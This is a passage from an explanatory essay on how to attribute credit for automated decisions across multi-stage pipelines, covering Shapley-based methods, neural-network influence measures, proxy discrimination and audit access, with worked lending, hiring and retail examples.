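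A cutoff is harder to handle than multiplication. In an invented example, a bank approves anyone with a credit score of at least 620, and the reference person has 615. Applicant A has a longer credit history, which adds 60 points, and a missed payment, which subtracts 50, so A scores 625 and gets the loan. Applicant B's longer history adds only 50 points and a missed payment subtracts 50, so B scores 615 and doesn't get it.

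| Applicant | Input | Effect on score | Credit passed back | Shapley value of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Longer history | +60 | +6 | 1 |
| A | Missed payment | −50 | −5 | 0 |
| B | Longer history | +50 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | Missed payment | −50 | 0 | −1/2 |

A's score is 10 points above the reference, and those 10 points get all the credit for the approval, so each point is worth 0.1. The two inputs then get +6 and −5, although the decision can't change by more than 1. B would have got the loan without the missed payment, yet the missed payment gets no credit because B's score equals the reference score. Averaging over many reference people helps in B's case, but some of them will have scores very close to A's, which produce the extreme values. The problem is smaller if the bank's model returns a probability instead of a yes or no.

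### A simulated lender

Chen and colleagues tested G-DeepSHAP with data on home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's home. They removed an existing risk score from the data because it was opaque, and divided the remaining 22 features among three simulated companies. One company used its features to produce a fraud score, and another used its features to produce a credit score. The third, a bank, combined both scores with its own features to predict which borrowers would be good risks. Given one good and one bad borrower, the bank's model ranked the good one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

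When the researchers explained the bank's model alone, they found that the fraud and credit scores were extremely important. That doesn't help an applicant who can't see what went into the scores. Passing the credit back to the scores' own inputs showed that the fraud score relied heavily on how long ago the applicant's oldest credit account was opened, and favoured older accounts. The credit score relied on the time since the applicant's last missed payment.

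Oddly, a shorter time since the last missed payment counted in the applicant's favour. This may be because the dataset uses negative numbers as codes for people who have never missed a payment. If so, the attribution describes the model correctly but would mislead an applicant who took it literally.

The companies could produce such an explanation without sharing their models. The bank calculates how much credit each score gets and sends the figures to the companies that supplied the scores. Each company divides its score's credit among its own inputs and returns the result, which the bank passes on to the applicant. The bank and the companies all have to cooperate and use the same reference people. The bank also has to send a separate figure for each reference person, because the rescaling factor differs between them. In the experiment, this would mean 100 figures per score for every applicant.

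A company could also lie about its inputs. The bank can check that the shares it gets back sum to the credit it sent, but a false split can have the same sum.

To test whether the attributions reflected which inputs mattered, the researchers replaced either the five inputs that received the most positive credit or the five that received the most negative credit, and measured how far the prediction moved. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as KernelSHAP and IME, two sampling methods that need access to every model in the chain, and was several orders of magnitude faster. G-DeepSHAP also did much better than LIME and was about ten times as fast.

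This test is good at showing whether a method has missed an important input, but less good at checking how the method splits the credit. In the multiplication example, replacing any one input reduces the output to zero, so a split of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 would pass as easily as the correct one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee implementation invariance, so two programs with the same outputs can get different attributions. They consider it better suited to debugging models and finding leads for scientific research, and recommend exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. They still see it as promising for credit scoring, where the exact methods can't be used because companies refuse to share their models. But lending is a high-stakes decision, so the approximation could do harm in their main example.

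### Putting credit on the links

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) avoids the dependence on stage boundaries by assigning credit to the links between variables instead of the variables. It represents the system as a graph in which an arrow, or edge, runs from each variable to whatever it affects. Each edge passes a value to its target. At first, all edges carry the reference person's values. The analyst then switches them to the applicant's values one at a time.

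The analyst must switch the edges along one path, from an original input to the final output, before trying another branch. Every edge on that path gets credit for any change in the output. The analyst then averages this credit over all possible orders of the branches.

Wang and colleagues define an explanation boundary to describe what this achieves. The boundary is a line across the graph that separates the original inputs from the final output, and everything on the output side counts as the model. In the lending example, one boundary has only the bank's model on its output side, and another also includes the fraud and credit models.

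Shapley Flow satisfies efficiency, which means that the credit on the edges crossing a boundary sums to the total difference in output. It also satisfies boundary consistency, which means that an edge crossing two boundaries has the same credit for both. It is the only method that satisfies these two properties and versions of the dummy and linearity axioms.

They also imply conservation of flow, meaning that the credit entering an intermediate score equals the credit leaving it. When the boundary moves from just before a score to just after it, it crosses the edges out of the score instead of the edges into it. The total credit crossing the boundary and the credit on all the other edges stay the same, so the edges into the score must together carry as much credit as the edges out of it.

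In the multiplication example, the output changes only when the analyst switches the last of the three paths. Each path comes last in a third of the orders, so each original input gets 1/3 wherever the company puts the boundary. Two of the paths go through $s$, so the edge from $s$ to the output gets 2/3 and the edge from $z$ gets 1/3.

The bank's own model treats $s$ and $z$ identically, though, and an analyst who saw only that model would give them 1/2 each. With Shapley Flow, the credit a score gets from the bank depends on how many inputs were used to compute that score. So the bank can't work out its part of the explanation alone, although it can with G-DeepSHAP. It would have to keep rerunning its model as the other companies changed their inputs.

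Assigning credit to edges is especially useful when effects cancel, as they can in the parole example. Suppose that being 20 instead of 40 adds six months to a defendant's sentence through the risk score but directly subtracts six months. Shapley Flow assigns +6 to the route through the score and −6 to the direct edge, so a reader can see both effects even though they sum to zero.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict survival from health data on 9,932 people, then applied the method to it. In one case, they compared a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old reference person. Replacing inputs independently gave age a credit of 0.10 towards earlier death. Including age's indirect effects, such as the one through blood pressure, raised this to 0.16. The conditional approach, which uses the correlations in the data, gave −0.26, as if being older protected people. The person's magnesium level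 was typical of someone older than 40, so learning the true age lowered the predicted risk.

Shapley Flow's main drawback is that it needs a complete causal graph. Wang and colleagues said they drew theirs from a limited understanding of the causal relationships. In a pipeline, the links between stages are part of the design, so an auditor can look them up. Links within the original data, such as the effect of education on income, still require assumptions or must be left out.

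Sun and colleagues object that conservation leaves an intermediate variable with no contribution of its own, because it can only pass on what it receives. This is true of a fixed program that computes a score only from its inputs, but an interviewer may add a personal judgement that isn't in the applicant's file. Wang and colleagues deal with this in their experiments by adding a separate source of "noise" to each variable. An auditor could similarly treat the interviewer's judgement as another original input.

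Sun and colleagues' own method, DAG-SHAP, also gives credit to edges. On census data, its average error with a neural network was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the next best method. But they built the benchmark themselves with a related method, and left Shapley Flow out of the comparison.

### Sharing credit between a cause and its effect

Causal Shapley values also count indirect effects, but give the credit to variables. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value of a set $S$ of inputs as the expected output when the analyst sets those inputs to the person's values $x_S$ and lets the others respond:

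$$v(S)=\mathbb E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)].$$

For instance, if $S$ contains the season but not the temperature, setting the season to winter makes low temperatures more likely, whereas QII would leave the temperature unchanged.

Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. With independent replacement, the two days have nearly the same explanation, because the model relies mostly on temperature. Causal Shapley values differ between the two days, because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

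The difficulty is that a cause and its effect have to share the credit. Suppose a lender computes a credit score from income alone and a bank then uses only the score. An applicant's income raises the bank's output by 1 compared with a reference person. Different methods divide this as follows:

| Method | Credit to income | Credit to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement of the bank's inputs | 0 | 1 |
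| Causal Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | 1 | 0 |
| G-DeepSHAP or Shapley Flow | 1 at the first stage | 1 at the second stage |

The causal Shapley value averages over both orders of setting income and the score. If the analyst sets income first, the score changes with it and income gets all the credit. If the analyst sets the score first, setting income afterwards changes nothing, so income gets no credit. The asymmetric Shapley value uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, so income gets all the credit.

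Wang and colleagues criticise causal Shapley values because a variable can lose importance when something it affects is added to the graph. In the lending example, if another company turned the credit score into a second score before the bank used it, income's share would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. A company could therefore reduce a sensitive input's share by adding stages that do nothing. Giving full credit at each stage makes more sense in a pipeline, as long as nobody adds the figures for different stages together.

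Heskes and colleagues defend sharing credit as closer to how people judge causes, since people may consider several possible scenarios. They accept that people tend to credit the root cause when events follow each other in time, as they do in most pipelines. But they warn that a causal link with no effect can change the asymmetric values a lot. Suppose a model outputs the XOR of two independent inputs and the output is 1. Each input gets 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even though the first input has no effect on the second.

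### Influence inside a neural network

A neural network is also a chain of stages. Each layer has many units that compute numbers from the previous layer's output. Shayak Sen and Anupam Datta, two of the three people who introduced QII, later worked on measuring the influence of these units.

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, cut a network into two parts, so that $h$ computes the units' values from the input $x$ and $g$ computes the output from those values. The influence of unit $j$ is the average rate at which the output changes with the unit's value $z_j$:

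$$\chi_j=\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\left[\left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)}\right].$$

As with QII, the analyst chooses a quantity of interest, such as how much higher the network's score is for "sports car" than for "convertible". The analyst also chooses the set of cases $P$ to average over, such as all pictures of sports cars. For that comparison, the most influential units responded to the car's roof.

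They also built classifiers for one kind of object by keeping only the network's most influential units for that object. The reduced network for chainsaws recognised 71% of chainsaw pictures, while the full network recognised 14% and a network that kept the most active units recognised 21%. A unit can be very active without affecting the decision. The same distinction between association and influence motivated QII.

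Unlike QII, the measure bases a unit's influence only on how the network behaves on cases that can occur. Leino and colleagues adopt this axiom because the network's behaviour on other cases is unpredictable. This avoids the problem of people who could not exist, but the analyst needs access to the network's internals, and the output has to vary smoothly. Another of their axioms is that a unit's influence doesn't depend on where the analyst cuts the rest of the network, so the measure doesn't have G-DeepSHAP's problem with stage boundaries.

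But these influences don't sum to a fixed total. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, propose a measure that does, called conductance. The analyst moves all the inputs gradually from the reference values $x'$ to the actual values $x$ and adds up the change in the output $F$ that passes through unit $y$:

$$\text{Cond}^y(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

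The variable $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from $x'$ to $x$, and the derivatives are evaluated at that point. The conductances in any one layer sum to $F(x)-F(x')$. In the multiplication example, all three inputs equal $\alpha$ along the way, so $s=\alpha^2$ and $z=\alpha$. The conductance of $s$ is $\int_0^1 \alpha\cdot 2\alpha\,d\alpha=2/3$, which leaves 1/3 for $z$. Shapley Flow gives the same split.

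Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a unit computes $y=-x$ and the output is $y$. When $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1. The unit's conductance is −1, which matches this change, but its influence is +1.

Leino and colleagues reply that influence and attribution are different, and they see no reason why influences should sum to the total. They seem right about this example, where both values are correct. The influence is +1 because raising the unit's value would raise the output, and the conductance is −1 because the change that passed through the unit lowered the output. They also point out that even in voting theory, not every power index sums to a fixed total. According to the analysis they cite, whether to use such an index depends on how independent the voters are.

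Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the measures by removing groups of units, called filters, from an image recognition network. For 100 images, the correlation between a filter's score and the effect of removing it was 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for a measure similar to that of Leino and colleagues. The correlation was 0.92 for a simpler measure, a unit's value times its rate of influence, but Dhamdhere and colleagues say that this kind of test artificially favours that measure.

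*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) applies the same idea to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The method starts with the score for one possible next word and passes credit backwards through the network's components to the representations of the input words. Components that lower this score get negative credit.

### Newer methods for chains of models

A trading system is a good test of propagation because each stage produces a number and the final result is easy to measure. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, follow features of share prices through a model that sets how much of each share to hold. These holdings determine how much the system trades and what it earns. The last stage is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by its volatility.

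For each feature, the method calculates how each stage's result would change if the feature's signal became slightly stronger, then uses the chain rule to carry the effect to the next stage. The results had a correlation with Shapley values estimated directly for the Sharpe ratio of about 0.76 when the model used decision trees and 0.90 when it was a neural network. This is good evidence that propagation can approximate an end-to-end attribution, though a correlation of 0.76 leaves room for large errors about single features.

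Features that mattered at one stage didn't always matter at the next. Some had little effect on the holdings but caused a lot of trading, which an explanation of the holdings alone would not have shown. A feature could therefore improve returns before trading costs but reduce returns after those costs were deducted.

Liang and colleagues also used the attributions to strengthen or weaken each feature's signal without retraining the model. Over 2006 to 2024, this adjustment raised the neural network's Sharpe ratio after costs from 0.58 to 0.83, mainly because the system traded about half as much.

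The method wouldn't work in a filtering pipeline. Slightly strengthening a signal that is far from a cutoff doesn't change the result, so the calculated effect is zero even for an input that decides the outcome. The effects are also rates of change, which don't have to sum to a fixed total.

*AME* (2026) divides credit among people and organisations that contribute to AI-generated content. It calculates Shapley values at each stage and multiplies them by a weight between 0 and 1 for how important the next stage's product is later on. It also assumes that every stage adds noise, so the information that survives from an early stage shrinks exponentially with the number of stages after it. But in the looping pipelines discussed earlier, an early input can keep or even gain influence if later stages use it again.

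In some systems, one AI agent plans the work and others carry it out. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) credits each worker with the difference its removal would make to the result, and credits the planner with a fraction of the average of the workers' positive credits. This requires far fewer calculations than the Shapley value, but the credits don't necessarily add up to the total. If two workers each find the right answer and either would have been enough, removing one makes no difference, so both workers and the planner get zero. Unary QII has the same problem with inputs that can replace each other.

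*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), which describes a system of eight agents working in sequence, is more pessimistic. It argues that users' experience of the result can't be traced to a particular agent, and that such systems are hard to decompose cleanly because their stages are partly random and the outcome is subjective. Reusing the same random numbers can control for the randomness, but the subjective outcome is harder to handle because someone has to judge the result of every altered run.

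## Whether information about the final decision is enough

To pass credit back through a chain, an analyst needs access to every stage, or at least the cooperation of whoever runs it. Bower and colleagues asked whether that is necessary, or whether good information about the final decision would do. If "the final decision" means the rule at the last stage, the answer is clearly no, because a test of that rule misses whatever the earlier stages did. A harder case is an auditor who can submit any record at the start of the pipeline, as often as they like, and see the result at the end. Even this auditor can't answer every reasonable question about the pipeline. The argument goes like this:

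1. An input's end-to-end QII depends only on the population and on the final decision that the pipeline gives to each possible record.
2. Two pipelines can give the same final decision to every possible record and still reach it differently.
3. Two such pipelines have the same end-to-end QII for every input and every quantity of interest.
4. Some questions have different answers for the two pipelines.
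5. End-to-end QII can't answer those questions.

The first premise follows from the definition of QII, at least for pipelines whose decisions involve no randomness. The quantity of interest describes only the final decisions before and after a redraw, not the stages that produced them. An analyst computes set QII, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index from the same decisions, so adding them to the report doesn't help. One example is enough to establish the second premise. The fourth premise is the most disputable, since someone could hold that a difference which never changes a decision isn't worth knowing.

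### Two pipelines that hire the same people

Suppose a recruitment agency and an employer screen job applicants in two stages. Of 100 applicants, 50 would pass a skills test and 20 have a gap in their employment history, and passing the test is independent of having a gap. In one pipeline, the agency rejects everyone with a gap and the employer tests the rest. In the other, the agency gives the test and the employer rejects anyone with a gap. Both pipelines hire the same 40 people. The table gives the average QII for each pipeline. To measure influence on the employer's decision, the analyst holds the agency's decision fixed.

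| | Agency checks for gaps | Agency gives the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, end to end | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Test, end to end | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gap, on the agency's decision | 0.32 | 0 |
| Test, on the agency's decision | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gap, on the employer's decision | 0 | 0.16 |
| Test, on the employer's decision | 0.4 | 0 |

Ten applicants would pass the test but have a gap. If the law forbids rejecting people for gaps, perhaps because many gaps come from parental leave, these ten have a good complaint. They should complain about the agency in one pipeline and about the employer in the other, but they can't tell which from the end-to-end figures.

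Sonna and Grastien (2025) prove in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* that whenever another input can reveal a protected attribute, one can build two programs that make the same decision about every real person, although only one is biased by the usual test of changing the protected attribute alone. Like the earlier programs whose two inputs always match, these can still be told apart by their decisions on impossible records, whereas the two hiring pipelines make the same final decision on every record.

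Sonna and Grastien respond by changing the definition of bias. In their example from German credit data, a man called Yahya gets a good credit rating. The facts that guarantee this rating don't include his gender, but they include being single and borrowing to buy a car. No woman in the data fits both. Because the explanation fits only men, they count the decision as biased. This conclusion seems premature, since the absence of such women from one dataset hardly shows that single women never borrow to buy cars.

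The same argument applies to language models. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behavioural tests can't distinguish between two hypotheses about a model if both predict the same behaviour in the tests. Records of the model's internal activity might distinguish them, but the paper doesn't claim that current tools can guarantee this.

### Finding the stage to repair

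Anyone who wants to improve a pipeline also needs to know which stage to work on. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words for what is in the picture. A language model, which never receives the picture, turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a ranker picks the best one. Online workers rated the captions of 1,000 photographs, and 57.8% were satisfactory.

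One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had produced the word "blender" with a fairly low score of 0.57, the language model had used it in an implausible sentence, and the ranker had chosen that sentence. The caption alone doesn't show how much each component contributed to the error.

The researchers therefore had people correct the output of one stage, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and asked for new ratings. Correcting the detector brought a gain of 18%, the language model 3%, and the ranker 27%. The system's designers had expected work on the detector to help more than work on the ranker. Someone who had only photographs and captions couldn't have run this experiment.

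### A retailer that infers pregnancy

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) makes the best case for looking inside a system. It starts with the American retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for using customers' shopping to predict which of them were pregnant and advertising baby products to those customers.

A retailer with detailed purchase records can always make such a guess, so a rule against knowing protected information cannot work. Datta and colleagues instead propose "use privacy", which forbids a system from basing decisions on protected information or on proxies for it. They allow exceptions, and leave it to people with legal and ethical expertise to judge which uses are acceptable.

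They describe four rules a retailer might use to choose who receives an advertisement. As a numerical example, suppose each customer has bought one of four equally common products. Only pregnant customers buy prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion, and only the others buy alcohol or camping gear. Half of the customers in each group look at advertisements.

- Explicit use: the retailer reads pregnancy from its pharmacy's prescription data and advertises to pregnant customers.
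- Inferred use: it advertises to customers who bought vitamins or lotion.
- No use: it advertises to customers who bought vitamins or camping gear.
- Masked use: it advertises to customers who bought vitamins or lotion and look at advertisements, and to customers who bought neither and don't look at them.

In the masked case, the retailer hides what it is doing by sending some advertisements to people who aren't pregnant. This costs it almost nothing, because those people won't look at them. To remove the association completely, it also has to skip the pregnant customers who don't look at the advertisements, which costs equally little.

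| Rule | Association of pregnancy with getting the advertisement | Average QII of the pregnancy field | Average QII of purchases | Association of pregnancy with the condition on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | none used |
| Inferred use | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| No use | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Masked use | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

QII detects explicit use, and comparing who gets the advertisement detects inferred use, but neither distinguishes masked use from no use. Yet under the masked rule, every customer who looks at the advertisement got it because the retailer inferred that she was pregnant.

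End-to-end tests could still detect the masked rule, though. An auditor who examined only the customers who look at advertisements would find a perfect association with pregnancy. Datta and colleagues claim only that separating the two rules from outside is "non-trivial", which is fair, because a retailer with hundreds of inputs could hide the pattern in a subgroup that nobody thinks to check. An auditor who has the program can read the condition "bought vitamins or lotion" and test it.

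### The definition of proxy use

Datta and colleagues formalize this by splitting a program $p$ into an inner part $p_1$, which computes an intermediate result, and the remainder $p_2$, which uses that result to produce the output. In a pipeline, $p_1$ might be the whole first stage. The program has $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-proxy use of a protected attribute $Z$ if some split gives an intermediate result whose association with $Z$ is at least $\varepsilon$ and whose influence on the output is at least $\delta$.

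The influence is the average QII of the intermediate result. The analyst keeps one person's record $X$ but replaces their intermediate result with that of a second person, $X'$:

$$\iota(p_1,p_2)=P\big(p_2(X,p_1(X))\neq p_2(X,p_1(X'))\big).$$

For the association between the intermediate result $W=p_1(X)$ and $Z$, they use

$$d(W,Z)=1-\frac{H(W\mid Z)+H(Z\mid W)}{H(W,Z)}.$$

Here $H(W\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $W$ given $Z$, and $H(W,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 1 if $W$ and $Z$ determine each other and 0 if they are independent. Under the masked rule, the condition "bought vitamins or lotion" has an association of 1 with pregnancy and an influence of 1/2, so the program has $(1,1/2)$-proxy use.

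The measure works in both directions because a one-way measure would forbid nearly every program. With enough data about people, one can predict almost any protected attribute from all the data together. If only the last digit of a ZIP code reveals race, a program that uses only that digit uses a perfect proxy, but the whole code isn't a perfect proxy because race doesn't determine the other digits.

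The thresholds still matter a lot. A customer's purchase shows whether she is pregnant, but knowing whether she is pregnant only narrows the purchase down to two products, so the raw purchase record has an association of 0.5 with pregnancy. Its influence under the harmless rule is also 0.5. An analyst who set both thresholds at 0.1 would flag the harmless rule too, and would have to rely on human judgement to clear it.

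A low association can also hide a strong proxy. Suppose a fact is true of 5% of the members of a protected group, which makes up half the population, and of nobody else. Anyone the fact is true of is certainly a member of the group, but its association with the group is only about 0.02. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) criticizes averages in general for this reason. Sharma, who works for a lending company, writes that regulators still provide no agreed metric for proxies, and that lenders often sort their inputs into green, yellow and red lists.

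Sharma's alternative is to look for any range of an input's values in which the protected group is unusually common. How common it has to be depends on the group's share of the population, $\pi$, and on a chosen strength of evidence, $B$:

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

With $B=19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require evidence about 32 times as strong for the small group. The test examines inputs one at a time, so it would miss a proxy made from several inputs. But an auditor with access to intermediate results could also apply the test to those results.

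### Why no definition can rely on behaviour alone

Datta and colleagues would have preferred a definition that didn't depend on how someone wrote the program. They list four properties that such a definition should have:

- Explicit use: if a program reads the protected attribute, and changing it can change the output, the program has proxy use of it.
- Preprocessing: if a program has proxy use, and someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation from its other inputs that always gives the same value for people in the population, it still has proxy use.
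- Dummy: adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- Independence: if a program's inputs are independent of the protected attribute, it doesn't have proxy use of that attribute.

They prove that no definition has all four properties if it depends only on the population and the program's output for each input. For the proof, let $Z$ be 1 for the half of customers who are pregnant and 0 for the rest, let $X$ be a coin toss, and let $Y$ be $X$ XOR $Z$, which is 1 if $X$ and $Z$ differ.

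1. A program returns $Y$ XOR $Z$. Changing $Z$ changes the output, so by explicit use the program has proxy use of pregnancy.
2. Someone gives the program $X$ as an extra input, which it ignores. By dummy, it still has proxy use.
3. Since $Y$ always equals $X$ XOR $Z$, someone replaces $Y$ with that calculation. The program now returns ($X$ XOR $Z$) XOR $Z$, and by preprocessing it still has proxy use.
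4. This expression always equals $X$, so $Z$ no longer affects the output. By dummy, one can remove $Z$, and a program that just returns $X$ has proxy use of pregnancy.
5. But $X$ is a coin toss that has nothing to do with pregnancy, so by independence the program doesn't have proxy use.

Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining proxy use in terms of the program's text. The program "($X$ XOR $Z$) XOR $Z$" has proxy use because its text contains $Z$, and replacing one of the two appearances of $Z$ can change the output. The program "$X$" has no proxy use because its text doesn't contain $Z$. Both programs return the same output for every record, and $Z$ has an end-to-end influence of zero in both.

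The theorem is correct, but one can question whether a good definition should have all four properties. A program that uses pregnancy twice, so that the effects cancel, treats nobody differently. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) describes a proxy's effects as running along several causal paths and aims to build predictors in which those effects cancel. On that view, one should give up the preprocessing property, because computing the protected attribute isn't wrong if it has no effect in the end. Someone who thinks a retailer shouldn't work out who is pregnant at all will want to keep that property. The theorem shows that one has to choose, and the choice depends on what the rule is meant to prevent.

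### Finding and removing proxies

The detection algorithm goes through every expression in a program, such as each condition and branch of a decision tree. It calculates the expression's association with the protected attribute and its influence on the output, and reports the expression if both reach their thresholds. To repair a program, a second algorithm tries replacing a reported expression, or one near it, with a constant. It keeps the replacement that reduces accuracy the least while bringing the association or the influence below its threshold.

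In the main experiment, Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on about 48,000 census records to find customers with high incomes. They treated marital status as protected and left it out of the training data. The algorithm found that the tree relied on the "relationship" field, which is little more than a detailed version of marital status. When they removed that field too and trained a new tree, it contained another proxy, which combined age, sex and losses on investments. This proxy's association and influence were both 0.1.

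Deleting suspicious fields didn't solve the problem because other inputs usually carry the same information, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes. Deleting all three remaining fields could have made the predictions much worse. The repair algorithm removed the proxy and left most of the tree unchanged.

They also trained models on other data, each time without the protected attribute, and judged the proxies that they found.

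| Prediction | Protected information | Proxy | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive use among Indonesian women | Religion | Low education | Possibly inappropriate |
| Poor grades among Portuguese students | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Appropriate |
| Having a student loan | Health | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
| Having a credit card | Health | Income below a cutoff | Justifiable |

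No one could make these judgements without knowing which intermediate result served as the proxy. A school that knew only that predicted grades are correlated with drinking could not tell whether to worry.

To measure how much repair changes predictions, the researchers inserted a decision tree that predicted alcohol use into random places in a tree that predicted grades. The algorithm found the inserted tree every time because it checks every expression. After repair, the share of students whose predictions stayed the same fell linearly as the inserted tree's influence increased, so removing a proxy with little influence changes few predictions.

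*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) applies the same method to discrimination. It examines the promotion exams at issue in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about 118 firefighters in New Haven. The association with minority status was 0.044 for the promotion rule as a whole, but 0.051 for its lieutenant branch and 0.060 for its captain branch. Everyone who qualified for promotion to lieutenant was from the majority. Combining branches can therefore partly hide an association. However, the differences here are small, and an auditor could have found them from outside by analysing the two exams separately.

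### The case for looking only at the end

A person who contests a decision often doesn't need information about the individual stages. Rerunning the whole process with a corrected entry shows whether the error changed the decision, and knowing which stage the entry affected adds nothing to the claim. That knowledge could even mislead, because the next stage may cancel out a large influence at the previous one.

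A deeper objection is that inner stages may be arbitrary, because the same function can be written in many ways. A measure that depends on how the program is written may reflect the programmer's habits more than how the system treats people. The masked retailer could replace its condition with four checks joined by "or", one for each product combined with whether the customer looks at advertisements. The condition "bought vitamins or lotion" would then no longer appear in the program, and the program's strongest proxy would be the raw purchase record, with an association of 0.5, the same as under the harmless rule. Datta and colleagues accept that a determined company could evade their method in such ways, and they assume that the company cooperates.

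Neural networks make the problem worse, because nobody wrote down the steps they follow. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR and searched it exhaustively for explanations of how it did so. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each part, an average of 535.8 different assignments of logical steps to its units fitted the data. As they made the networks larger, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. They suggest that predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation. But an auditor who wants to prove that a network infers pregnancy would need to rule out the explanations in which it doesn't.

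This objection is much weaker against the stages of a real pipeline. When an agency sends an employer a list of ten names, somebody has chosen those names and ruled out the other applicants. An auditor can find the boundary between the two organisations without interpreting anything. The objection still applies within each stage, where the boundary between one calculation and the next can be as arbitrary as in the retailer's program.

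Information about a system's internal workings is also harder to get. The detection algorithm needs data on who has the protected attribute and access to the program itself, which companies like to keep secret. Retailers seldom record pregnancy, so an auditor checking whether a retailer infers it might have to infer it too. Datta and colleagues defend this because the auditor has a different purpose, and they recommend using an internal auditor or a trusted third party. Publishing a report for each stage also weakens privacy protection for the people in the data, since the privacy losses add up. However, the companies in the simulated lending experiment could explain a joint decision without showing each other their models.

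### Why stage reports aren't enough either

An auditor who has the complete rule for every stage can run the rules in order and calculate any end-to-end influence. A report that lists only each stage's influences doesn't allow this, because it leaves out how the stages interact. Through such interactions, two rules that each pass equal shares of men and women could together hire no women.

A report on each stage can also make a fair system look unfair. Dwork and Ilvento show that parts that look unfair separately can form a fair system.

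Reports on accuracy have the same weakness. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) define a "self-defeating improvement" as a change that makes one model better at its own task but a later model worse, even after the later one is retrained. A model might become better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs as identical. A later model that uses its output to recognise breeds would then fail.

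The following example, which isn't from the paper, shows how this can happen when two models feed a third. Borrowers repay only if they have a steady income, as 80% do, and no other large debts, as 50% do, and the two facts are independent. One model predicts repayment from income alone and is right 60% of the time. Another predicts it from debts alone and is right 90% of the time. The bank's model approves a loan only when both predict repayment, and it is always right. The developers of the income model then switch it to debts, which raises its accuracy from 60% to 90%. Both models now give the bank the same information, and the accuracy of the bank's model falls from 100% to 90%. Retraining the bank's model can't help, because it no longer receives any information about income. A report on each of the first two models would show that one had improved greatly and neither had got worse.

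Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians. Nushi and colleagues found a similar case in the caption system. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people corrected the list, the language model assigned too low a probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person, which was worse than the original caption. To find such interactions, they recommend correcting several stages in combination and rating the final output each time.

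### Which questions need which information

As long as one can change the inputs and rerun the whole pipeline, information about the final decision is enough to answer questions about results, but not questions about who caused a result or how.

| Question | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Would correcting this entry have changed my result? | One rerun of the whole pipeline with the corrected entry |
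| How much does a recorded attribute, such as gender, affect who gets the job? | End-to-end QII, for individuals and groups as well as on average |
| Do men and women get the job at different rates? | Final decisions by group |
| Which organisation rejected me, and why? | Each stage's decision about the applicant, and the influences on it |
| Which stage should we improve? | Trial corrections to stages, alone and together, with the effect on the final output |
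| Does the process infer something it shouldn't, and act on it? | Intermediate results, data on the protected attribute, and the influence of those results on the final decision |

Answering the last three questions requires a record of what each stage passes to the next, and answering the last two also requires a way to change that information and rerun the remaining stages. An organisation could give an auditor this access without publishing anything about the stages. The public could then get end-to-end reports, while the auditor checked for forbidden inferences and told rejected applicants whom to complain to.

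## Scores that feed someone else's decision

When a lender buys credit scores from another company, neither can explain a refusal alone. The scoring company knows how it calculated the score but doesn't decide on the loan, and the lender usually doesn't know what went into the score. If they cooperated, they could trace the refusal back through the score to its inputs. Where they don't, the law has to settle who owes the applicant an explanation. In Europe, this depends partly on how heavily the lender relies on the score.

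### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

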